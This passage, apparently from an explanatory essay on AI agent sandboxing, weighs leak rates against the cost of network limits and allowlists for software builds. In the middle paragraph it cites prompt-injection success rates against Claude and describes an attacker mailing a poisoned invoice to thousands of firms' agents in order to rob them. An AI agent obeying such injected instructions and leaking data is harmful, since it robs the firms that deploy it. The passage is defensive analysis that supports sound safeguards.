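At the same failure rate, a company that runs a million scripts a day would have ten leaks a day, at a total cost of $200,000. A single user might never experience a leak and could reasonably regard the limits as wasted effort, so the company that provides the agent is in a better position to set the defaults.

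Average failure rates also apply only when nobody is trying to cause failures. An attacker can choose the input and try again. On a benchmark cited by Anthropic, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who sends the same invoice to 10,000 firms whose agents have open network access can expect to rob about ten of them.

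Limits cause more problems when a task needs the access they restrict. A software build has to download packages, and it will fail if the allowlist leaves out a source it needs. The developer can start with the package sources the project already uses and add others when a build fails. The limits will still block some harmless builds, and a developer working on a public project with no credentials in the sandbox may sensibly choose looser ones. If the sandbox contains a folder of clients' invoices, a leak would be much worse than an occasional failed job.
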